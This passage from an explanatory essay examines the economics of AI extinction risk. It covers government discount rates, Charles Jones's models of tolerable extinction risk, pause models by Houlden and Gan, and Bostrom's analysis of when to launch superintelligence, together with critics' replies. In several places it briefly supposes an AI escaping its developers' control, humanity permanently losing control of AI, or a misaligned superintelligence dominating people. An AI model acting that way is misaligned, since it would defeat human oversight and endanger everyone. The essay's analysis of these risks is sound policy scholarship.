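This exception covers most of the measures at issue in AI policy, since people fund safety research expecting it to reduce the risk. The model contains no such measure, but one is easy to add. If every year that humanity survives has a value of 1, the expected value of the future is 1/M, or 100 years at a yearly risk of 1%. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% adds about 11 years, while cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500. The paradox is real to that extent, because removing one danger achieves little if others will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

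For a single dangerous event, by contrast, eliminating a 20% risk at launch protects twice as much expected value as eliminating a 10% risk, provided that later dangers are the same. Learning that a launch is more dangerous than people thought therefore strengthens the case for making it safer and weakens the case for projects such as sea walls, which are useful only if people survive the launch. Patience also affects how much extinction risk people would accept for faster growth, a trade-off that the economist Charles Jones has modelled.

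### The rates governments use

British officials appraise public projects using the Treasury's Green Book. Until October 2026 its standard discount rate was 3.5%, made up of 2.5% from the Ramsey formula and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The rate for health and life was 1.5%, because the Treasury left out the 2% for growth. Both rates fell for effects more than thirty years away. For projects lasting over fifty years, officials also had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, so that ministers could see how much wealth this preference transferred from the future to the present.

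Freeman and Groom found that the 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If it had covered only extinction, it would have implied a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% in the discount rate but justifying it by a different kind of risk, since most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well. For projects that mainly help in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations, they would replace the 1% addition with a 0.5% reduction. The same reasoning might apply to plans for containing an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

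For the rest of the rate, they set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1.25 and g at 1.5%. They then subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters and, after comparing the result with bond yields and other evidence, settled on 2%. The risk of economic disaster lowers the rate because people who live through a collapse badly need whatever earlier generations saved for them. This is consistent with *The Paradox of Doom*, where a greater danger raises the rate, because the danger there is extinction, which would make savings useless.

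On 28 October the government changed the approach to discounting in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), cutting the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, as Freeman and Groom had recommended (University of York, 2026). They had also proposed abolishing the separate rate for health. Officials would instead convert health benefits into money, raise the price of health each year as incomes grow, and then apply the ordinary rate. If the price rose by 2% a year, the value of saving a life would fall by only about 1% for each year of delay. Future health benefits would therefore lose value more slowly than future money, provided officials kept raising the price.

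Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5%, though they admitted there is little good evidence about society's preferences. CETEx, a research centre that made a submission to the review, wanted it set to zero. Freeman and Groom also recommended dropping the second calculation, which leaves out pure time preference. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately.

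American policy has moved in the other direction. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guide to analysing regulations, requires agencies to use two discount rates. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* gives these as 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with a default of 2%, and the National Law Review reported that the rate would gradually fall to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s. Early in 2025 the Trump administration reinstated the 2003 text. That April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guide for federal programmes.

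The 2003 circular tells agencies to discount health effects at the same rate as money. If a rule has important effects on later generations, they may add a calculation at a lower but still positive rate. At 7%, a million lives saved in 200 years count as about one life today. The choice of rate also matters within the lifetimes of many people alive today. If an AI safety rule prevented 100 deaths in thirty years' time, an agency would have counted them as about 55 under the 2023 revision. It must now count them as about 41 at 3% and 13 at 7%.

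## How much extinction risk could growth and longer lives justify?

The delay example is only about who survives. A successful superintelligence might also make the survivors many times richer, and economists have asked how large a chance of extinction that wealth could justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built two models of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that American Economic Review: Insights published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the first model, a society decides how long to keep using a dangerous AI, and in the second, it decides whether to take a single gamble.

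### What a year of life is worth

Weighing income against death requires a common unit. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, expressed per expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million and avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to be killed, and most people could not raise that much to escape certain death.

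Jones uses about $10 million as a typical American figure. For a forty-year-old with forty years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year.

A year of life is worth more than a year's spending because an extra dollar adds less to people's well-being the richer they are (diminishing marginal utility). When they pay for safety, they give up their least important spending, such as a newer car. Death would also take away the food and shelter that their first few thousand dollars buy.

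How quickly extra money loses its value matters a great deal if AI might make people fifty times richer. Jones measures it with γ (gamma), the same quantity as μ in the Ramsey formula. If c is consumption relative to today's American average, and death counts as zero, a year's well-being is:

- **γ = 1 (log utility):** 6 + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, without limit.
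- **γ = 2:** 7 − 1/c. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total never reaches 7.
- **γ = 3:** 6.5 − 1/(2c²). Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the total never reaches 6.5.

All three formulas give a year of life a value of 6 at today's consumption, but they differ in how far wealth can raise that value. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would raise it by only about a sixth.

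### When to switch off a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by a proportion g for each year it runs, and each year carries a risk δ of killing everyone. (Here δ is the extinction risk, not pure time preference as in the Ramsey formula.) Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and any survivors then consume the same amount for ever. If u(c) is a year's well-being at consumption c, society wants to maximise:

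e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years of use. Running the AI slightly longer adds g × c × u′(c) to a year's well-being, where u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. It also puts u(c) at risk with probability δ. Society should therefore stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. Population size and the discount rate make no difference, since they scale the gain and the loss equally.

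With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop taking the risk once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches ten when ln c is 4, or when consumption is about 55 times today's. Growing that much takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when people are 57% richer.

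| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only five. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. It should do so only if the yearly risk is below about 1.67%. At 1.5%, even with log utility, society would use the AI for less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

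People with different incomes would disagree about when to stop. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept the 2% yearly risk that an average American refuses. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, and would refuse even the 1% risk. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones suggested that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more danger from AI. He also warned that the entrepreneurs who design it may be more willing to gamble than the average person. The disagreement matters because everyone would bear the same extinction risk, including people who would refuse it.

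### A single gamble

In the second model, AI poses a risk of extinction only once, at its launch. If humanity survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year instead of 2% or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. AI may leave this rate unchanged or halve it, raising the average to 200 years.

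Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date. Discounting and deaths reduce the weight of later years, while births increase it. He sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1%, which together with 1% mortality gives an effective rate, r, of 2%. With γ at 2, the value of the future is then 7/r − 1/(r + g), and the calculation is short:

- Without AI, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
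- With 10% growth, it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342.
- With 10% growth and half the mortality, r falls to 1.5% and the future is worth about 458.

At the highest acceptable extinction risk, taking the gamble is worth 325, the same as declining it. For growth alone, that risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, it is 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
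|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, replacing fast growth with infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because wealth can add at most one unit to the value of a year of life, which is now six. Longer life adds more years, each worth at least six. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as in the same units because both determine whether people are alive, so diminishing returns to money do not affect how people trade one for the other. If AI halved mortality but did nothing for growth, the acceptable risk would still be about 26%.

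In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or less, a singularity has infinite value, and society should take any risk short of certain extinction to reach it. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values. But HM Treasury sets γ at 1 for ordinary public spending, and Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25. In the model, those values would justify extinction risks of about 36% and 17% for 10% growth alone. These values were chosen to compare gains to richer and poorer people when appraising projects such as bridges, and hardly anyone would want to use them to set a tolerable level of extinction risk.

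The second model can also be applied to the delay example, where the risk is 10% now and 9% in a year. With γ at 2, 10% growth and no change in mortality, both risks exceed the acceptable maximum of 4.9%, so developers should launch neither now nor next year. If a successful launch halves mortality, both risks are acceptable, but waiting is slightly better. The year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.69 in the simple head count. The required reduction is smaller partly because people lose less by waiting for AI that only halves mortality than for AI that ends death from age and disease.

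### Why caring about the future can favour the gamble

In the singularity case without longer lives, Jones finds that giving more weight to later generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when he lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. This is because ordinary growth would make later people rich anyway, so AI would mainly make them rich sooner, while extinction would deprive them of everything.

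If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The effective rate becomes 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. Dividing seven by these rates gives about 1,270 and 14,000, so the future with AI is worth roughly eleven times as much. Even a one-in-ten chance of that future therefore seems better than the certainty of a future without AI.

Most of that additional value comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. After a thousand years, the population would be about 150 times as large as it would be without AI. His sum counts all of those people in full, as the total view does.

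Mortality affects the sum only by changing how many people are alive at each date. One person who lives for 200 years contributes as much as two people who live for 100 years one after the other, if they are equally well off. If people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population was the same size as it would have been without AI, halving mortality would add nothing to the sum, and the acceptable risk would go back to 3.1%. Yet most people would say that those who lived twice as long had benefited.

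Jones anticipates the worry about population growth with another example, in which the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed time, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans doubles the population once, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. So a high figure does not depend on population growth, but 50% is well below 91%, and the example still counts a larger population as an improvement.

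The 29% figure for fast growth depends less on population ethics than the 91% figure does. If the birth rate is zero and people discount their own future by 1% a year, the same arithmetic applies to only the people now alive. The 91% figure can't be read this way, because without births, a combined rate of −0.45% would mean that people cared more about later years than about earlier ones.

Another way to count longer lives gives a more moderate answer. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, describes a version of Jones's model with separate discount rates for society and for individuals. The planner adds up whole lifetimes, and each person discounts their own later years at 1%, even if society barely discounts later generations. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years then makes each lifetime worth a third more, and the acceptable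 extinction risk in a singularity is about 25%.

Any theory that maximises expected total welfare faces a more general problem. As Houlden notes, it would always favour a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling total welfare. After ten such gambles, the chance that anyone was still alive would be less than one in a thousand.

### How far to trust the numbers

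Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to illustrate the trade-off. In the second model, he instead calculates the highest risk that society should accept. Somebody still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below 4.9%, and expert estimates differ by far more than that. Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

The value placed on life matters as much as γ. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that, with γ at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, a benevolent planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28% for AI that raises growth to 30% a year. Jones's formulas give about 16% for the same growth, γ and discount rate.

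The gap arises because Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero for someone living at a subsistence minimum, rather than basing the value of life on what people pay for safety. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which for an average American would put the minimum at less than a dollar a year. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption instead of six, and people would already be so close to the ceiling on well-being that growth could add almost nothing.

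Their planner would nevertheless accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the launch, because everything after that date, discounted at 3% a year, makes up only about 0.28% of the total. Under log utility, which has no ceiling, the acceptable immediate risk is 45%. It rises to 88% if the discount rate falls to 0.2%, because the gap between fast and ordinary growth keeps widening and the lower rate gives later years more weight. Less discounting can therefore raise the acceptable risk even when AI does not lengthen anyone's life.

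Jones also treats a risk of extinction as no worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction. Suppose one policy is certain to kill 820 million people, a tenth of humanity, while another has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion. Each person's risk is 10% either way, and the two policies rank equally in the model. Counting later generations does not change this, because the model's population grows at a fixed rate, so losing a tenth of people now would leave every later generation a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been.

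Births can make up for scattered deaths but not for extinction, so Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people have this instinct and that it would lower his cutoffs for acceptable risk. Curran's ex post argument would raise them, because it gives scattered deaths more weight than a shared catastrophe.

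Both of Jones's models have only two kinds of outcome, extinction and a prosperous future. If people were rich and long-lived but had permanently lost control of their societies, the models would count that as a complete success. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

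### Adding safety work and competition

Jones's first model leaves out safety research, though he notes that delaying AI may be best while the risk can still fall. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), estimates how much to spend on lowering that risk. Houlden added pauses to the first model, and 2% yearly growth while the AI is switched off. When γ is close to 1, growth with AI is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, adding the 2% growth without pauses shortens the best period of use from 37 to 15 years, because people no longer depend on the AI to get richer.

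Houlden then tested a six-month pause before using an AI that produces 30% growth. He assumed the pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause did slightly more harm than good because it postponed the growth. It helped only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by the larger amount. In those cases, it could raise the value of the future by over 3%.

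He also looked for the best length of pause if each year of waiting lowered the risk by about a tenth. At first he found that pausing was worthwhile only for some combinations of low γ, low discounting and fast safety progress, where the best pauses included ones of 5 and 13 years. In August 2025 he reported that his code contained an error, and that correcting it makes pauses worthwhile in cases where his table had none. His original finding that pauses are rarely worthwhile is therefore unreliable.

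In Houlden's model, the risk falls simply because time passes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) makes progress depend on how a company divides its computing power between safety research, research on stronger models and serving customers. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during 18 months of development at full speed. A regulator wants to limit monthly risk to about 1% without delaying any stage of development by more than a year.

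In Gan's solution, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the original development schedule up to a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep to that schedule, instead of half, and can put the rest into further safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both limits. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years.

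If Gan's catastrophe were as bad as extinction, lowering the risk from 75% to 8% would make it acceptable to someone who agreed with Jones's original figures and set γ at 2, provided AI also halved mortality. Growth alone would not justify an 8% risk, and 75% is far above every cutoff. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's scenario, if the research achieves less than 57% of the assumed reduction, no plan can meet both limits, and the regulator has to allow either more danger or a longer delay.

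All these calculations assume that one planner or regulator decides for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms instead. Once the market is large enough, the firms race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a firm that held back would still be exposed to the risks its rivals create. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it more dangerous in some markets and less dangerous in others. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each improve the outcome under some conditions.

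## Should superintelligence be hurried for people now alive?

Jones's calculations include the well-being of people born after the launch. In a working paper on the timing of superintelligence, which began circulating in February 2026, Bostrom instead works out which launch date would give people alive today the longest and best lives, and leaves later generations for future work. The choice surprised readers who remembered his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

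### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation might kill her, but without it she runs a small risk of death every day, and the risk adds up. Some opponents of AI development compare it instead to Russian roulette. Bostrom finds that misleading because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will still die if nobody builds superintelligence.

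His simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases the average remaining lifespan when:

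(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

The general formula allows for a change in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. If life became twice as good, the limit in the 20-year case would rise from 33% to 67%. In the 1,400-year case it would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%.

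The 97% figure depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount their own later years at 3% a year, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years now, and an average of 1,400 more is worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%. On his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people now alive have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the version he posted for discussion he calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" is the safer word because the result changes so much with the assumptions.

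### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's timing model the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by the same proportion every year, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. The expected remaining years of life, if the launch comes after t years, are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the share of people who survive until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow (1/m₁). The risk falls at a continuous rate r, which is about 0.105 if the risk drops by 10% a year.

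Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. The two balance when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk drops by 10% a year, p* is 18.6%. Developers should launch immediately if the risk is already lower, and otherwise wait until it falls to that level. The wait is about eight months from a starting risk of 20% and over nine years from 50%. If the risk drops by 50% a year, p* is 3.4%. If it drops by only 1% a year, people now alive should accept a risk of 69%, because too many of them would die while waiting for it to fall further.

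The longest waits therefore come from slow but steady progress. From a starting risk of 95%, the best delay is about 17 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 31 years at 1%, and under five years at 50%. (The table in the paper has 14.3 years for the middle case, apparently a misprint, since the formula gives 31.)

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. He discounts later years at 3%, assumes life after the launch is twice as good, and gives additional years less value as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, but a formula that counts all years equally implies they should be indifferent to it. He therefore raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling the total then makes a life about 1.67 times as valuable.

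| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | no delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
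| 50% | 1% | no delay | 29.1 years | no delay | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

The refinements change the best delay by a few years at most when safety work makes reasonable progress, but they can change it by decades when progress is slow. The risk remaining at launch can also be high. With all three refinements and progress of 10% a year, someone who starts with a 50% risk should launch when it has fallen to about 21%.

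Better quality of life after the launch strengthens the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is better at any risk above 34%, however good life would become. Once the benefit is large enough, the choice depends on people's chance of living to receive it, which waiting can raise.

A more serious difficulty is that the death rate in Bostrom's model is too high. If everyone faces the same constant risk and has 40 years left on average, 2.5% of people must die every year, including the first. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year, more than three times the rate in his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

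In the delay example, the risk falls from 10% to 9% in a year, a relative reduction of 10%. The starting risk of 10% is already below the p* of 18.6%, so an immediate launch is best under his formula, whereas waiting was better under the head count. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, p* is only about 6%. If progress continued at the same pace, the best delay would then be more than four years. From a starting risk of 20%, it would be around ten years, compared with eight months when p* is 18.6%.

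### Building quickly and deploying slowly

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. Later, the easier problems will have been solved and progress will slow down. He assumes the following rates for illustration:

- **Before the system exists:** the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year.
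- **The first 3.6 months afterwards:** 70% a year.
- **The next year:** 25% a year.
- **The next five years:** 5% or 10% a year.
- **After that:** 2% a year.

At these rates, a pause of 1.3 years removes nearly half the risk that remains when the system is ready. If the system existed today, with the lower rate in the five-year phase, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a 5% risk and 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%. For an 80% risk it would be 6.3 years, and the launch would then still have a 32% chance of killing everyone. The best pauses tend to stop when one phase ends and the next begins, because each further month then reduces the risk by less.

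These rates also give developers a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose the risk is 20%, the system is five years away and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year until then. On the normal schedule, developers should pause for 3.6 months and launch at a risk of about 8%. If they could build the system immediately, they should pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%, four years earlier. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then take time before launching it.

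The gain from hurrying again depends heavily on the death rate. At 2.5% a year, about 87% of people now alive can expect to survive an accelerated launch, against 80% on the normal schedule. At the real rate, the figures are 88.7% and 88.2%. Impatience for a better life would still favour the earlier date, but the gain in survival that makes the argument so forceful shrinks from about 7 percentage points to 0.5.

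Testing can work better than any fixed delay. In Bostrom's model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, so a single test hardly distinguishes it from one with a 10% risk, but repeated failures are informative. In one scenario testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and in another it lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years. The benefit depends on developers being willing to hold back a system that fails.

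His main models also assume that the new system harms nobody before its launch. Yet an undeployed system can be dangerous, as in the Hugging Face incident. Bostrom considers a world in which the death rate doubles once such systems exist, and the best pause for a 20% risk then falls from 1.3 years to under seven months. But in his calculation, safety work reduces only the risk from the launch. If earlier work also produced better ways to contain a system during the pause, time spent before building it would be more valuable than he calculates.

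Somebody must also carry out the pause. Bostrom most favours having the leading company use up its lead on safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. However, he puts the current lead at a few months, too short for many of the pauses he calculates. Government bans could last longer, but he fears that they would exempt military projects or become permanent. As a compromise, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

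Amodei would slow down earlier, before models reach critical levels of capability. Both men think a pause is most useful when researchers can learn about dangerous models from the ones available. They disagree about whether that point comes before or after the dangerous system exists. If today's models are already similar enough to their successors, there is more to gain from studying them and less reason to hurry towards the successors.

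### Old and young, sick and healthy

Using an average remaining lifespan hides large conflicts of interest between people of different ages. Replacing the 2.5% in the formula for p* with one person's death rate gives the result for that person. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is falling by 10% a year. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year, launching immediately is better than waiting if the risk is below about 50%. For a 60-year-old with a 1% chance, the limit is about 8%. A healthy 20-year-old is already as safe as everyone would be after the launch, so judged by length of life alone, she does better to wait while she is young and the risk is still falling.

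Poor and unhappy people also have more reason to want an early launch, because they lose less if it fails and gain more if it succeeds. Concern for loved ones can also change when people want the launch. A grandmother may prefer a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, who may want to hurry for hers. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In Bostrom's illustration, a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might benefit from a hundred dollars as much as a poor man would, but prioritarians would still rather the poor man had the money. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should favour a shorter timeline than utilitarians who count only people now alive, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and have the most to gain from an early launch.

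The argument is less straightforward for age than for poverty, because it isn't obvious whether the old are worse off than the young. Bostrom considers four ways of judging:

- **Years remaining.** The old have fewer, so their interests get extra weight, which favours an earlier launch.
- **Years already lived.** The young have had fewer, which favours a later launch.
- **Total length of life.** In rich countries, people aged about 80 may have the shortest expected total, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. This also favours an earlier launch.
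- **A "full cup".** Dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. The young then have far more to lose, and the best launch date is significantly later.

He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each at 30, and one dose of a drug would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less. He answers the full cup idea by arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age because people are often ill, lonely or in pain, and that a successful superintelligence might change this. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

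All four measures rank people by the lives they can expect without superintelligence. A prioritarian who judges ex post must also consider that a failed launch would give every child now alive a very short life. For example, a five-year-old who would live to 73 without a launch could expect to reach about 1,405 if one succeeded. If all years count equally, launching now is better for her than never launching as long as the risk of failure is below 95%. If the value of a life is instead the logarithm of its length, which gives priority to people whose lives are short, that limit falls to about 52%. Giving priority to the worse off can therefore count against launching as well as for it.

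### Caring about more than one's own lifespan

Several critics think Bostrom takes too narrow a view of what people now alive want. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend life enormously. But he cares about future generations, and a calculation based on his own years of life leaves out this concern. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

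Readers who discussed the paper online disagreed about how strong such concerns are. Some pointed to falling birth rates and a survey in which people asked directly did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. Others replied that governments plan to keep nuclear waste contained for centuries, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent to worldwide infertility, even if everyone alive stayed happy.

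Even a modest concern for later generations can change the best time to launch. One reader proposed a test in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people now alive in the basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Someone who accepted the sacrifice could wait nearly 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

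In reply to such criticism, Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of what matters. He says it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one of several theories that share influence in a "moral parliament", and he thinks it useful to work out what each implies separately. Philosophers often work this way, and the paper states its restriction openly. Häggström nevertheless accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. A reader who remembers the surgery analogy and the advice to be swift could easily forget that both depend on leaving out later generations.

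A component with a small weight can also determine whether waiting is justified. In the delay example, when later people were counted on the total view, a far smaller reduction in risk was enough to justify waiting. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compared humanity's interests with those of self-interested actors. Humanity faces other dangers while it waits, so accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational even for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Binder warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such actors would launch a safer system sooner.

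### A chance of extinction or certain deaths

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One reader concluded that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is acceptable for 1,400 more years of life, then so is a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% those years. Almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous. Yet it would leave about 246 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares about later generations has a reason to think the launch that risks killing everyone is worse.

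Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A guaranteed death toll would also make the lives of survivors and victims very unequal, which some egalitarians consider bad in itself.

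The first reply is correct, but it also applies to the more elaborate models, since they measure only expected benefits to people now alive. The distinction between killing people and letting a technology develop is less helpful to companies, because they would build and launch superintelligence themselves, knowing the risk.

### Other medicine and uncertain cures

Weaker AI systems or ordinary research could also produce treatments for ageing that let people live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make waiting more attractive. In his basic model, assuming progress of 10% a year, if such treatments cut the death rate by nine-tenths, people should wait until the risk falls to 1.7% instead of 18.6%. The treatments need not exist yet, because a breakthrough that people can confidently expect already raises their chances of surviving the wait.

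Critics objected that he estimates safety progress phase by phase but not how likely such a breakthrough is. He treats it as a separate scenario and calculates the delays in his main tables on the assumption that it will not happen. The omission matters most for long delays, since new treatments usually need years of clinical trials. It also matters more for people in their thirties than for the 85-year-old, who may not live long enough to benefit.

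The benefits of superintelligence are also uncertain. Suppose a launch that kills nobody has only a one-in-ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing. For people who count all their future years equally, the highest risk of death worth taking instead of never launching is still 77%, because the possible gain is so large. For people who discount later years at 3%, it is about 7%. Doubts about the cures are therefore close to decisive for people with the more ordinary preference for nearer years, though easy to dismiss for those who value all years equally.

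The calculations assume that everyone would get the longer life, but even if the treatments worked, they might be expensive or their owners might withhold them. Some survivors might also be worse off than if they had died, for example if a few people used the superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence may be even higher than 97%, perhaps as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone, but that is reassuring only if the people it spared had lives worth living.

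### Whose operation is it?

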